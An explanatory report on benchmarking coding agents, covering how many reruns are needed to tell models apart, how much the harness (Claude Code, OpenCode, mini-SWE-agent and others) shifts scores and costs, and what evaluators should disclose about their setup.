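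On this task, repeated attempts nearly closed the gap between the two GLM models. The best of three attempts with GLM-5.3 Flash had a median score of 0.7473, compared with 0.7482 for one attempt with GLM-5.3. At list prices without discounts for cached text, three Flash attempts cost about $1.90 and one GLM-5.3 attempt cost about $9.50. But the score the agent could check ranked the attempts almost exactly as the hidden score did, and few bug fixes have such a reliable check.

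The study's main weakness is that it used only one task. Fifty-two runs average out most of the variation between runs but can't reduce the variation between tasks. When the researchers tested the finished programs on a million flights from 2007, GLM-5.3's lead fell from 0.0091 to 0.0027, far below the original 95% interval of 0.0066 to 0.0115. Detecting a lead that small would take about 82 runs of each model. If shifting the data by one year can change the lead this much, a different programming task could change it even more.

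The two GLM models also ran on consecutive days through a hosted service, so a change at the host could have contributed to the gap. The researchers think this is unlikely, because a smaller comparison on a single day found a similar lead. The researchers didn't test any closed models, so evaluators can't apply the figure of 21 runs to a comparison between a frontier model and a small one. They would have to measure the standard deviation again for the new models and tasks.

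### Which comparisons need many runs

Very few runs are needed to tell apart models that differ widely in performance. Opus 5.5 led Qwen3.8-27B by 36 points on Liu and Han's hard tasks. Even without pairing, the standard error of that gap is about 9.5 points, so one run of each model is enough to establish that Opus 5.5 is better at such tasks. The size of the gap is much less certain and could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 55 points. More runs on the same 45 tasks would narrow that range only a little, so adding tasks would improve the estimate more.

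Models with similar scores are much harder to rank. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) asked agents to make whole programs run faster and compared eight of them over three rounds. The top two and the last kept their ranks in every round. Grok 4.6, a closed model, beat GLM-5.3-Flash in two rounds and lost to it in the third, and their averages were only 0.6 points apart. Comparing a closed model with a light open-weight one can therefore also take many runs if the two perform similarly.

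Harness comparisons also usually need many runs. Liu and Han cite a study in which five harnesses running the same model scored within 4.9 points of one another, while twelve models in the same harness spanned 16.8 points. They also report that earlier studies of this kind ran each combination only once or twice, which is too few to trust a difference of a couple of points.

The table shows roughly how large a gap must be for an evaluator to have an 80% chance of detecting it with one run of each model. It assumes pass rates near 70% and uses Wang's approximation for paired comparisons, so it applies to models with fairly similar scores.

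| Number of tasks | Smallest gap likely to be detected |
|---|---|
| 50 | 18 points |
| 100 | 13 points |
| 500 | 6 points |
| 1,000 | 4 points |

More trials per task can lower these figures by averaging out run noise, but new tasks lower them faster because they also average out task noise. In an example by Miller with 198 questions, increasing the answers per question from one to ten reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. By the same formula, using 1,980 different questions, answered once each, would reduce it to about 4.2.

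Good coding tasks take a lot of work to write, though, and a team may have only 60 suitable changes in its own history. It should use all of them before repeating any. Jarmak recommends running each configuration at least three times and deciding beforehand on the smallest difference that would change the decision. If a team would switch to the cheaper model unless it were at least 10 points worse, it doesn't need to pay for enough runs to detect a 2-point gap. Reruns are also worth the cost when the user needs to know pass^k, because new tasks can't show whether an agent would solve the same task twice.

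## Separating the model from the harness

More runs make a configuration's score more precise, but they don't separate the model's effect from the harness's. If Opus 5.5 in Claude Code beats Qwen3.8-27B in mini-SWE-agent, either the model or the harness could be the reason. Published estimates of how much the harness matters differ widely. Switching harnesses moved a model's pass rate by 27 points in one study, but in another it changed about as many results as rerunning the same harness.

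### Three ways to compare models

The simplest design is to run every model in one shared harness, as CAISI and the DeepSWE leaderboard do. This estimates how much better one model is than another in that harness. The models get the same tools and instructions, so a difference in tools can't explain the gap, but the harness may still suit one model better. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when they moved to another.

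An evaluator can instead run each model in its maker's harness, such as Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and an OpenAI model in Codex. This gives many buyers the comparison they want, between products they would actually use, but it can't show whether the model or the harness caused any difference. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026), which classifies coding agents by 12 features of their source code, raises the same problem about studies of agent behaviour that compare agents with different models and different harnesses.

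It isn't clear how much a model gains from its maker's harness. On Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 36 or 37 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 21 in DeepSeek's own command-line harness and between 19 and 23 in the other three. But *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) quotes a leaderboard on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Six frontier models scored within 4.9 points of one another in the standard harness, so moving only Opus 4.5 to its maker's harness would have given it a lead of almost ten points.

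The most informative design is a full grid, which runs every model in every harness. It estimates each model's average lead, each harness's average lead, and how much the gap between two models depends on the harness. It is also the most expensive design. Seven models in three harnesses make 21 configurations, and each needs at least two runs because a single run can't separate how well a model suits a harness from luck.

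### Why a model has no score of its own

Nobody can measure a model's coding ability with the harness taken away, but a grid lets an evaluator split each score into parts:

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction

The model effect is how far a model's average score across the harnesses is above or below the overall average. The harness effect is how far a harness's average score across the models is above or below the overall average. The interaction is what remains of the score for a given model and harness after subtracting the overall average and both effects. If every interaction were zero, the gap between two models would be the same in every harness, and it would make sense to attribute that gap to the models themselves.

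The table shows the effect of a nonzero interaction on two of the models that Liu and Han tested. It averages two runs of each configuration on the 45 hard tasks.

| | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| HY4-Preview | 55.6% | 50.0% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45.6% | 60.0% | 52.8% |

The models have the same average, so both model effects are zero. OpenCode's average is 4.4 points higher than mini-SWE-agent's, so the harness effects are +2.2 points for OpenCode and −2.2 for mini-SWE-agent. Without an interaction, both models would score 50.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 55.0% in OpenCode. Each actual score is 5 points away from its predicted value.

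An evaluator who ran both models in the same harness could therefore report a 10-point lead for either one, depending on the harness, or a tie if the harness was Claude Code. Running HY4-Preview in mini-SWE-agent and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in OpenCode would give DeepSeek a 4.4-point lead, and swapping the harnesses would give HY4-Preview the same lead.

The average over the grid is also a tie, but only because it counts both harnesses equally. If three-quarters of users worked in OpenCode, an average weighted to match would put DeepSeek 5 points ahead. Which model is better therefore depends on the choice of harnesses and their weights.

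This pair is an unusually clear case, and some of the reversal is probably luck, since each score comes from only 45 tasks. On the larger set of easier tasks, DeepSeek's scores in the two harnesses differed by less than 2 points.

The gap between a frontier model and a smaller one is much harder to reverse. The harness changed the size of Opus 5.5's lead, but the model passed at least 36 of the 45 hard tasks in every run in every harness, and no other vendor's model passed more than 27 in any run.

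### Studies that found large harness effects

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested five harnesses on 350 bug reports in eight programming languages. One harness, OpenClaw, is general-purpose, and people also use it for jobs such as browsing the web. Every harness got the same task text and an hour per task, but kept its own system prompt, tools and stopping rules.

| Harness | GLM 5.1 | Qwen 3.6-flash | Gap between the models |
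|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 73.4% | 66.0% | 7.4 points |
| Hermes Agent | 71.1% | 62.6% | 8.5 points |
| ZeroClaw | 70.3% | 58.3% | 12.0 points |
| GenericAgent | 63.1% | 38.6% | 24.5 points |
| NanoBot | 60.9% | 47.4% | 13.5 points |

With Qwen 3.6-flash, the best and worst harnesses were 27.4 points apart. Zheng and colleagues also ran nine models in OpenClaw, where scores ranged from 48.6% for Seed 2.0-mini to 78.0% for GPT-5.5, a spread of 29.4 points. The similarity of the two spreads suggests but does not prove that the harness matters almost as much as the model.

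However, both ranges depend heavily on their worst entry. Without GenericAgent, the harness range falls to 18.6 points, and without Seed 2.0-mini, the model range falls to 16.6. With GLM 5.1, the harness range is only 12.5 points. The study covers just 17 of the 45 possible model-harness combinations, so it can't give an average harness effect across the nine models.

The last column of the table is more useful for measuring a gap between models. The gap measured with GenericAgent alone is more than three times as large as the gap measured with OpenClaw alone. With 350 tasks, chance is very unlikely to explain a difference that big.

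*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan et al., 2026) ran every combination of six harnesses, eight models and 106 tasks once. Averaged over the models, NanoBot scored 76.2 out of 100 and OpenClaw 52.4. The score is how much of the task the agent completed multiplied by a language model's rating of how well the agent worked, and any security violation reduces the score to zero. The gap in completion alone is nearly as large, 81.6% to 60.0%, so the rating isn't the main reason for the difference in scores.

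Zhang and colleagues argue that among frontier models of similar ability, the harness often matters more than the model. They tested GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three harnesses they built, running each combination twice on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal harness kept the whole history and never retried a failed tool call. The middle one shortened the history and retried failed calls. The most complete one also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state after a mistake.

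Moving from the minimal harness to the fullest raised GLM-5.1's score by 13 points and the other two models' scores by 8.5 points each. In each harness, the three models were at most 5 points apart. Each model came first in one of the three harnesses, by at most 2.5 points.

In the grid, the variance of scores (their average squared distance from the mean) averaged 18.5 across harnesses and 2.4 across models, a ratio of nearly 8 to 1. But the selection of models and harnesses almost guaranteed a high ratio, because the three models were chosen for their almost identical scores on a public coding leaderboard, while the harnesses were designed to differ.

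The same calculation on the average scores from Liu and Han's hard tasks gives roughly 12 across harnesses and 270 across models. Leaving out the strongest and weakest of their seven models cuts the figure across models to about 40. The ratio depends mostly on which models and harnesses an evaluator tests, so it doesn't show which matters more in general. Zhang and colleagues do limit their claim to models of similar ability, which excludes most comparisons between a frontier model and a small one.

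### Comparing a harness swap with a rerun

Zheng's and Yao's teams ran each configuration only once. Liu and Han reran at least some configurations of every model, so that they could compare the effect of changing the harness with the variation between identical runs. They tested Opus 5.5 and six models from Chinese developers in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. They did reruns in all three harnesses for five of the seven models.

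They counted flips, the tasks that pass in one run and fail in another. These are the results for the hard tasks:

| What differs between the two runs | Pairs of runs | Median share of tasks that flip |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22 | 13% |
| The harness | 21 | 13% |
| The model | 70 | 26% |

Switching the harness changed the outcome of about six of the 45 tasks, the same number as rerunning them without changes. Switching the model changed about twice as many. On the larger set of easier tasks, switching the harness also had about the same effect as a rerun for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the only model run twice on those tasks in every harness. Switching its harness changed 7% to 8% of outcomes, and rerunning it changed 6% to 8%.

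Flip rates alone can't prove that harnesses are equally good, because they don't show the direction of the flips. In a rerun, gains and losses mostly cancel, but a new harness that turned six failures into passes would raise the score by 13 points. Averaged over the seven models, Claude Code's pass rate on the hard tasks was 0.4 points higher than mini-SWE-agent's and 1.5 points higher than OpenCode's. Both differences could easily be chance, and the 95% intervals rule out an average difference of more than 5 points between any two harnesses. Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode each had the highest score on two models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied for the highest on the seventh.

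A harness that is better at certain tasks should keep winning them. Liu and Han checked this with the two Qwen models. In 12 cases, two harnesses got different results on the same task in both runs. The same harness won both times in five of these cases, and the winner changed in the other seven. When they compared the two models in the same way, the same model won both times in 10 of 15 cases. With samples this small, even 10 out of 15 could be luck, so this supports the main result only weakly.

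The agents' edits are more informative. The researchers compared the source files changed in two trials of the same task, scoring the overlap from 0 (no files in common) to 1 (identical lists). The overlap averaged 0.80 after a rerun, 0.79 after a change of harness and 0.74 after a change of model. All three figures are high because most hard tasks need a change to only one file, but the drop for a different model was too large to be chance.

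The larger task set gives tighter limits. Four of the models ran on it in all three harnesses, giving 12 pairwise comparisons between harnesses. In eight of them, the 90% interval for the difference lay entirely within 5 points of zero. The other four all involved OpenCode with one of the Qwen models, and Qwen3.8-27B did much worse in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. Across the four models, the average difference between Claude Code, a large commercial product, and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness, was only 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

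DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's results on this set show how a single run can mislead researchers into reporting a harness effect. In the first run, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, which was statistically significant even after correction for multiple comparisons. Across both runs, the lead was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

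### What the study can't rule out

With 45 tasks, Liu and Han would detect a 13-point difference between two harnesses only about half the time. With the larger set, they would usually detect a 5-point difference, but they could miss smaller effects on a single model. The study therefore shows that these three harnesses are similar on average, but it doesn't rule out differences for individual models.

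The conditions also weren't perfectly equal. Time limits differed for the Qwen models, and Claude Code reached models from companies other than Anthropic through a compatibility layer. But OpenCode with Qwen3.8-27B didn't pass noticeably more hard tasks when it had the longer time limit, and Opus 5.5 needed no compatibility layer in any of the three harnesses. Opus 5.5 did about 2 points better in Claude Code than in the others on the larger set, and no better on the hard tasks.

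The choice of benchmark could also make the harnesses look more alike than they are. Models have memorized some of the fixes in SWE-bench Verified, and a model that has memorized a fix needs less help from its harness to find the right file. Developers have also had years to tune their harnesses for this kind of bug report.

Liu and Han tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 400 spreadsheet tasks and 150 data-analysis tasks to see whether the result held for other kinds of work. On the spreadsheets, the intervals ruled out any difference of more than 2 points. On data analysis, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next. These results make it less likely that the similarity is limited to bug fixing, but they come from only one model.

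### How the harness changes the cost

Two harnesses with similar pass rates can cost very different amounts to run. GLM-5.3-Flash cost 3 to 4 times as much per hard task in Claude Code as in OpenCode. Over two runs, it passed 41 of 90 trials in Claude Code and 36 in OpenCode, a difference that could be chance. Each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode. But for Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more per trial than the cheapest.

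Part of the cost comes from the instructions and tool descriptions that a harness sends with every step. Liu and Han measured this text at about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. GLM-5.3-Flash averaged 88 steps per hard task in Claude Code, so this text alone came to nearly 1.5 million tokens for each of those tasks. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, with GLM-5.3-Flash's vendor charging 29% of the full price and DeepSeek about 3%.

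A harness with short instructions isn't always cheaper. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took so many more steps in mini-SWE-agent that it used more tokens and cost slightly more there than in Claude Code. The cost also depends on how much of the earlier conversation the harness keeps.

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 once each in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK on 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between harnesses and 4 to 10 between models, and most of those differences could be noise. But OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose.

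The 40-fold figure is probably wrong as a measure of token use. Goose's reported total for Qwen 3.6 Plus averages fewer than 800 tokens per turn, which would barely cover a short set of instructions, let alone the growing history. Goose reports only a combined total for what the model read and wrote, and that total may leave out text sent more than once. Vats and Golev acknowledge that differences in token counting may contribute to the gap. For OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, where they could use the same kind of count, the difference was only 1.4 to 1.8 times.

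The types of failure they found may matter more to users. In 14 of 100 trials, OpenHands-SDK accepted a plausible but wrong solution. They recorded no such failures in Goose, which tended to stop when stuck, or in OpenCode, which more often ran out of time. The choice of harness could therefore change how many mistakes a user has to catch without changing the pass rate much.

### Why the estimates differ so much

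Run-to-run noise can explain a harness difference of a few points, but not one of 27. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by at most 6 points.

How well the evaluator connects a harness to the benchmark can affect a model's score. SWE-bench scores a patch, which is a list of the exact lines to remove and add. When Zheng and colleagues ran GLM 5.1 in OpenClaw with a minimal adapter, the model had to write the patch itself in its final reply. It passed 19.1% of tasks, largely because 69.1% of the patches had mistakes that stopped them from applying. With a full adapter, the model edited the files and the benchmark software worked out the patch from the changes, which raised the pass rate to 73.4%.

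The model and harness were the same in both cases, yet the difference was about twice as large as any harness effect in the study. All five harnesses in the main comparison had full adapters, so this fault didn't cause the 27.4-point range. But the benchmark was built around OpenClaw, which scored highest with both models, and OpenClaw's adapter may have received more attention than the others.

It scored lowest in Yao and colleagues' study, where NanoBot came first, but NanoBot was one of the two worst harnesses in Claw-SWE-Bench. Harness scores, like model scores, evidently depend on how they are tested. Only 22 of Yao's 106 tasks involve software engineering. The others include reading a policy document and a sales table, then producing a summary file and a Word report. In 36.4% of failed trials, the agent broke the rules for the output, for example by leaving out required rows. A harness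 that helps an agent follow such rules may not help it much in fixing a bug.

Tight limits can also create a harness effect. Liu and Han took finished trials of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and counted as failures those in which the model had written more than about 7,900 tokens. The three harnesses had pass rates of 82.7% to 82.9% before this limit was applied. The rates then fell to 53.5% for Claude Code, 49.2% for OpenCode and 33.7% for mini-SWE-agent, a gap of about 20 points between the highest and lowest. A real limit could have a smaller effect, because an agent that knew about it might write less.

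This may explain part of the result from Zhang and colleagues, who allowed 50 steps per task and 4,096 tokens per reply. In their minimal harness, agents often found a plausible fix but ran out of steps. Liu and Han allowed 300 steps, and GLM-5.3-Flash averaged 55 to 88 steps on their hard tasks, depending on the harness. GPT-5.4's score also suggests that Zhang's limits were too tight. It reached only 63.5% in the best of Zhang's three harnesses, while CAISI measured 73% for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini on the full benchmark. Zhang's subset has about the same mix of difficulty as the full benchmark, so harder tasks probably don't explain the lower score.

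Switching between established coding harnesses with generous limits probably changes the average pass rate by a few points at most. That is enough to reorder similar models, but far too little to explain a 36-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B. A poorly connected harness or a tight limit can have a much larger effect, and readers can't tell if a result has either problem unless the evaluator describes the setup.

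### What a report should disclose

Zhang and colleagues propose that every benchmark result come with a "harness card" describing the agent's working environment, tools, context, control loop, records, checks and permissions. Evaluators could choose their own harness and fix it for all models or vary it deliberately, as long as they describe what they used. A company that doesn't want to publish its whole system prompt could still disclose the version, the limits and how it collected the results.

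The table combines the most useful parts of the card with lessons from the other studies.

| What to disclose | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Harness version and changed settings | Liu and Han cite a study in which 35 successive releases of one harness nearly doubled token use without a significant gain in score |
| Instructions, tools and network access | These determine what the model can read and do, and how much text each step resends |
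| Limits on steps, time and tokens | A limit can turn a tie between harnesses into a large gap |
| Handling of long histories and cut-off replies | One harness may continue a trial that another would end |
| Retries and automatic checks | In Zhang and colleagues' grid, adding checks and recovery to the middle harness raised scores by 1.5 to 9 points |
| How the evaluator collects the finished work | GLM 5.1 in OpenClaw passed 19.1% or 73.4%, depending on the adapter |
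| How each harness counts tokens | Totals that leave out repeated text can make a harness look far cheaper than it is |
| Results for each task, including reruns | Readers can compare a harness difference with ordinary run-to-run variation |

Zhang and colleagues suggest testing at least two models, each in the same two harnesses, to separate the effects of model and harness. Running each configuration twice takes eight runs. A team choosing between a frontier model and a smaller one could use the harness its programmers already have and one simple alternative, such as mini-SWE-agent. If the gap between the models is about the same in both harnesses, the team can be fairly confident that it doesn't depend on the usual harness. If the gaps differ by more than the reruns do, the report should give both gaps and name the harness for each.

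## Whether smaller models depend more on the harness

On Liu and Han's easier tasks, Qwen3.8-27B was 14 points behind Opus 5.5 in mini-SWE-agent and 23 points behind in OpenCode. Opus 5.5 scored 93% in both, so the gap widened almost entirely because Qwen3.8-27B scored lower in OpenCode. Results like this suggest that small models depend more on a good harness than frontier models do, and that a good enough harness could close much of the gap.

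Some small models perform much worse in particular harnesses, often because of a specific mismatch between model and harness. Some large models do too, and neither a model's size nor its score reliably predicts when this will happen.

### A reply limit that OpenCode handled badly

In OpenCode, 34 of 447 Qwen3.8-27B trials ended on a reply cut off at the cap of about 32,000 tokens. In 32 of those 34 trials, the agent hadn't changed any files.

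Claude Code prompts the model to continue when it hits the cap, and the model still passed 69% of the 52 trials in which this happened. In mini-SWE-agent, the model's longest reply was 13,000 tokens, so it never reached the cap.

Liu and Han's follow-up tests don't establish that the cap caused OpenCode's whole deficit of 8 to 9 points. They took 73 tasks on which an OpenCode trial had hit the cap, and ran each one twice with the original cap and twice with a cap four times as high. Passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 with the higher cap, but the increase could be chance (p = 0.076). Even if the increase is real, 13 extra passes over two runs add only about 1.5 points per run on the full task set. The true effect could be larger, because other tasks might hit the cap in a new run.

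In another test, Liu and Han gave OpenCode the prompt that Claude Code uses to tell the model to continue. They reran 41 tasks that OpenCode had failed after a cut-off reply or without editing anything. The pass rate was 63% with the prompt and 59% without it, again a difference that could be chance. Surprisingly, more than half of the new trials passed with nothing changed, so whether the model hits the cap on a given task evidently varies a lot from run to run. Liu and Han ran this configuration only once on the full set, so they can't tell whether a second run would show the same deficit.

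The cap probably causes part of OpenCode's deficit. The deficit shrank to between 3 and 5 points when all tasks on which either harness had hit a limit or lost a trial were excluded.

Comparing the two models in percentage points also makes Opus 5.5 look steadier than it may be, because it has so few failures. Its scores with its best and worst harnesses on these tasks differed by only 2 points, but its failures rose from 19 to 27, or 42%. Qwen3.8-27B's failures rose from 92 to 133, or 45%. Opus 5.5's eight extra failures could easily be chance, so they don't prove that it depends on the harness as much as Qwen3.8-27B does. But when a model passes nearly every task, a small change in points is also weak evidence that it depends on the harness less.

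Liu and Han also tried to handicap the older Opus 5 on the 45 hard tasks. They removed Claude Code's editing tools, then its shell, and then went back to a version of the harness from a year earlier. Opus 5 passed 34 to 37 tasks each time, compared with 35 or 36 normally. Its performance looks very robust to these changes, although here too the model may have been near a ceiling. Every configuration failed the same eight tasks in the first run of that round of tests, and the highest score in any run was 38, by Opus 5.5 in OpenCode.

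### Making a small context window go further

People who run small models on their own hardware often have little memory left for context, and a better harness can help a lot in that case. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis gave Qwen3.6-35B-A3B a window of 20,480 tokens and compared two versions of one harness. The control version keeps the full history in the prompt and ends the trial when the window is full. Once the window is half full, the improved version keeps the four newest tool results intact and cuts older ones down to their beginning and end. It also warns the model if the model keeps repeating a failing command.

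The improved version solved 72 of 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the control solved 43. Three other models also did better with the improved version. On SWE-bench Pro, with a 49,152-token window, the number of solved tasks rose from 31 to 72 out of 316.

With a window of 262,144 tokens, the two versions had similar results on both benchmarks. The benefit therefore came mostly from coping with a small window, a limit set more by the user's hardware than by the model. The control is also a harsher baseline than common harnesses, since Claude Code and OpenCode both compact the history. Few people would run a frontier model in such a small window, so the experiment provides little evidence about which kind of model depends more on its harness.

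On FeatureBench, the hardest of the three benchmarks, the agent solved too few tasks for any benefit to show clearly in the number solved. That number went from 2 to 3 out of 183, although the average share of required tests that the agent fixed rose from 11% to 20%.

### A harness that nearly closed the gap

*LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain for a small model. Each task contains roughly 100,000 tokens of text or code, and only an exactly correct answer counts. In one task, the agent has to find the 15 memos out of 700 that contradict the others. In another, it has to trace a calculation through 320 shuffled records.

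The researchers compared four harnesses with a baseline in which the model gets the whole text in one prompt and has no tools. RLM splits the text and sends the pieces to further model calls, and ReAct provides search tools. The table shows averages over four kinds of task.

| Harness | Qwen3.8-27B | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 60.0% | 60 points |
| RLM | 7.5% | 53.5% | 46 points |
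| ReAct | 0% | 43.0% | 43 points |
| mini-SWE-agent | 33.0% | 68.0% | 35 points |
| OpenCode | 38.5% | 40.5% | 2 points |

With the best harness for each model, Qwen3.8-27B gains 38.5 points and Sol gains 8, which halves the gap. Pham and colleagues conclude that weaker models tend to gain more. The reason is fairly clear for the tracing task, where OpenCode raised Qwen3.8-27B from 0% to 92%. With tools, the model can search for each record as it needs it instead of keeping track of the whole calculation in a single reply.

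The 2-point gap in OpenCode is misleading, though, because Sol scored almost 20 points lower there than with no harness. Sol's scores varied by 27.5 points, so a frontier model can also depend heavily on its harness. A low starting score doesn't guarantee a large gain. Kimi K2.6, a much larger open-weight model than Qwen3.8-27B, also started at 0% and never got above 1.5%. On the task of matching equivalent programs, Qwen3.8-27B scored 0% in every harness, while Sol scored 44% without a harness.

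These results also don't transfer easily to bug fixing. The jump from 0% to 38.5% measures the value of having a harness at all, but every coding agent has one, and a team choosing between OpenCode and Claude Code needs to know how much a better harness helps. The gain was also expensive, with Qwen3.8-27B in OpenCode costing an estimated $7.06 per task, compared with $0.82 for Sol in mini-SWE-agent, although the Qwen estimate includes no discount for repeated text.

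### Mismatches between particular models and harnesses

Yao and colleagues have expanded Harness-Bench to 300 tasks, seven harnesses and ten models. On the 274 text-only tasks, nine of the models scored within 10 points of their best in every harness. Qwen3.8-27B was the exception, with scores from 25.9 in Goose to 65.1 in OpenCode. Without Goose and NanoBot, its range would be 7 points, about the same as Sol's. GLM-5.3-Flash, another small model, had a range of 5 points.

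Qwen3.8-27B did worse in Goose partly because it kept calling a file-reading tool that Goose doesn't have. Other models read the files through the shell. But the researchers found calls to missing tools in only 33 of the 261 trials they inspected, too few to explain a 39-point drop. In some other trials, the model worked out what to do but never wrote the required files.

The other 26 tasks involve images or other non-text files, and here the largest mismatch affected a very large model. Kimi K3 scored 60.9 in Claude Code and 28.1 in Codex, while Sol scored 68.4 and 68.8. Depending on the harness, an evaluator could report that Kimi K3 trails Sol by 8 points (Claude Code), trails by 41 (Codex) or leads by 12 (OpenClaw). Kimi K3 did better in Codex than in Claude Code on the text tasks, so its low Codex score here seems specific to non-text files. Sol's scores also varied, from 54.5 to 68.8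 across all seven harnesses. With 26 tasks and one run of each configuration, a single task is worth almost 4 points, so none of these figures is precise.

The best evidence from coding that small models depend more on the harness comes from *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), which gives agents a chain of requests on the same project. GLM-5.3-Flash's chain completion rate was 29 points lower in Codex than in mini-SWE-agent, and it was also clearly lower in OpenHands and pi. Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 all stayed within 5 points of their mini-SWE-agent scores in Codex and OpenHands, though not in pi. Kimi K3 is open-weight, so openness can't be why GLM-5.3-Flash did worse.

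Yet GLM-5.3-Flash was one of the steadiest models in Harness-Bench, and its pass rates in Liu and Han's three harnesses were within 6 points of one another. The same small model can appear more sensitive to the harness on some benchmarks than on others. One possible reason is that an early mistake in a long chain of requests can spoil the later ones, which would magnify a small difference between harnesses.

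### Training a model for one harness

Some models depend on a harness because their developers trained them in it. A common way to improve a small coding model is to record an agent's successful trials in a harness and fine-tune the model to imitate them. The model learns to fix bugs, but it also learns that harness's tool formats and way of working. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, note that most public collections of such records come from OpenHands. They tested several fine-tuned models and their original versions in four harnesses on SWE-bench Verified.

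| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (original) | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B (fine-tuned) | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-32B (original) | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B (fine-tuned) | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |

The 29-point loss that Liu and Han cite is the Nebius model's drop from OpenHands to mini-SWE-agent. SWE-Lego had a larger loss in the same table, falling 44 points to 8.4% in OpenCode. OpenCode couldn't read the format of the model's tool calls, so most trials contained no usable action. An evaluator who saw only that score might conclude that the model can hardly program.

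Thangarajah and colleagues argue that fine-tuning causes the dependence on the harness, because the original models vary less. They do vary less in percentage points, but they also had fewer points to lose. The original Qwen3-32B fell from 29% to 8%, losing 72% of its successes, while the fine-tuned Nebius model lost 59%. Both fine-tuned models still beat their originals in every harness, except for SWE-Lego in OpenCode. The Nebius model gained most from fine-tuning in OpenHands, but SWE-Lego gained more in mini-SWE-agent (30 points) than in OpenHands (24 points).

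Training on more varied records doesn't fully solve the problem. Another fine-tuned model, Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1, was trained on records in several formats. It scored 51% in both OpenHands and Claude Code, but only 16% in mini-SWE-agent.

These models are fairly old, and newer ones may be less fragile. Qwen3.8-27B scored between 70% and 79% in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on Liu and Han's easier tasks from the same benchmark. Still, when a developer publishes a score from the harness it used for training, the gap to a frontier model will probably look smaller than it would in other harnesses.

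### Why there is no simple rule

*MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that score lower in a minimal harness generally gain more from a good one. It covered 12 models on everyday jobs that use services such as email and calendars. Each model ran three times in the minimal harness and in four popular ones. The average success rate was 49%, so most models' scores had room to rise or fall.

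Models scored 0.05 points lower on average with the popular harnesses than with the bare one. Models with lower scores on the bare harness gained slightly more from the popular ones, but the relationship was too weak to predict which models would benefit. On tasks where the agent has to ask the user for missing information, OpenHands had opposite effects on two models from the same company, raising Claude Sonnet 5's success rate by 10.3 points and lowering Claude Opus 4.6's by 10.7. Both effects appeared in all three runs.

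*MultiVerse* can't show whether very small models depend more on the harness, because it included only three open-weight models, all larger than Qwen3.8-27B. Yang and colleagues also fixed faults in the connections between models and harnesses before testing, which makes the comparison fairer but may remove some of the mismatches that hurt small models in practice.

Other studies disagree about whether smaller models depend more on the harness. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compared mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode on ten Qwen and DeepSeek models of varying strength. According to Wang and Huang's summary in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), stronger models gained less from the harness on bug repair and more on open-ended work. All ten models ran with reasoning switched off, which may have affected the result. When Liu and Han switched off reasoning in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its pass rate fell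 by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but not in OpenCode.

*It's Not the Capability* (Cho, 2026) uses "harness" to mean how detailed the prompt's instructions are. Qwen3.5 with 2 billion parameters passed 0% of tasks with a two-line prompt, 58% with a moderately detailed one and 4% with a very detailed one. A Gemma model of the same nominal size passed 92% with all three. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much stronger model than the Qwen one, fell from 96% with the short prompt to 58% and 67% with the longer ones. Cho ran only 24 tasks, once each, so these figures are rough, but they show that two models of the same size can respond very differently.

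Wang and Huang tested four models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters in five harnesses, including their own, on 18 tasks. They couldn't tell whether the harness matters more or less as models grow, because three other factors produced patterns that could be mistaken for effects of model size. One harness requires a reply format that the small models couldn't produce, so its scores stayed near zero while the others improved, and the spread between harnesses grew with size. The two best harnesses both had perfect scores on eight tasks, which made the spread shrink at the top. One model came from a different family, which produced a peak in the middle.

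With models this small, whether the agent produces anything at all often depends on the harness. In 127 of 357 trials, the agent left none of the required files, and 85 of those trials ended without an error. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, all 1,000 trials of Seed-Coder-8B in OpenHands ended in a harness error, as did all 1,000 in Qwen Code. The model passed only 0.6% of tasks in SWE-agent, so changing the harness could have little effect on its pass rate.

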